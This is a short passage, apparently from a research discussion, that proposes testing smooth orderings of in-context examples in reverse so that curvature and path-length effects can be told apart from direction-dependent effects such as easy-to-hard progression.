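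Experiments should also test each smooth order in reverse. Reversing an order doesn't change its curvature or path length, so if curvature matters, both directions should do about equally well, provided the examples nearest the question are the same in both. If the forward order did better, the benefit would have to come from something that depends on direction, such as moving from easy problems to hard ones or explaining an idea before using it. That would be closer to how a textbook progresses, but measuring it would require something other than curvature or path length.
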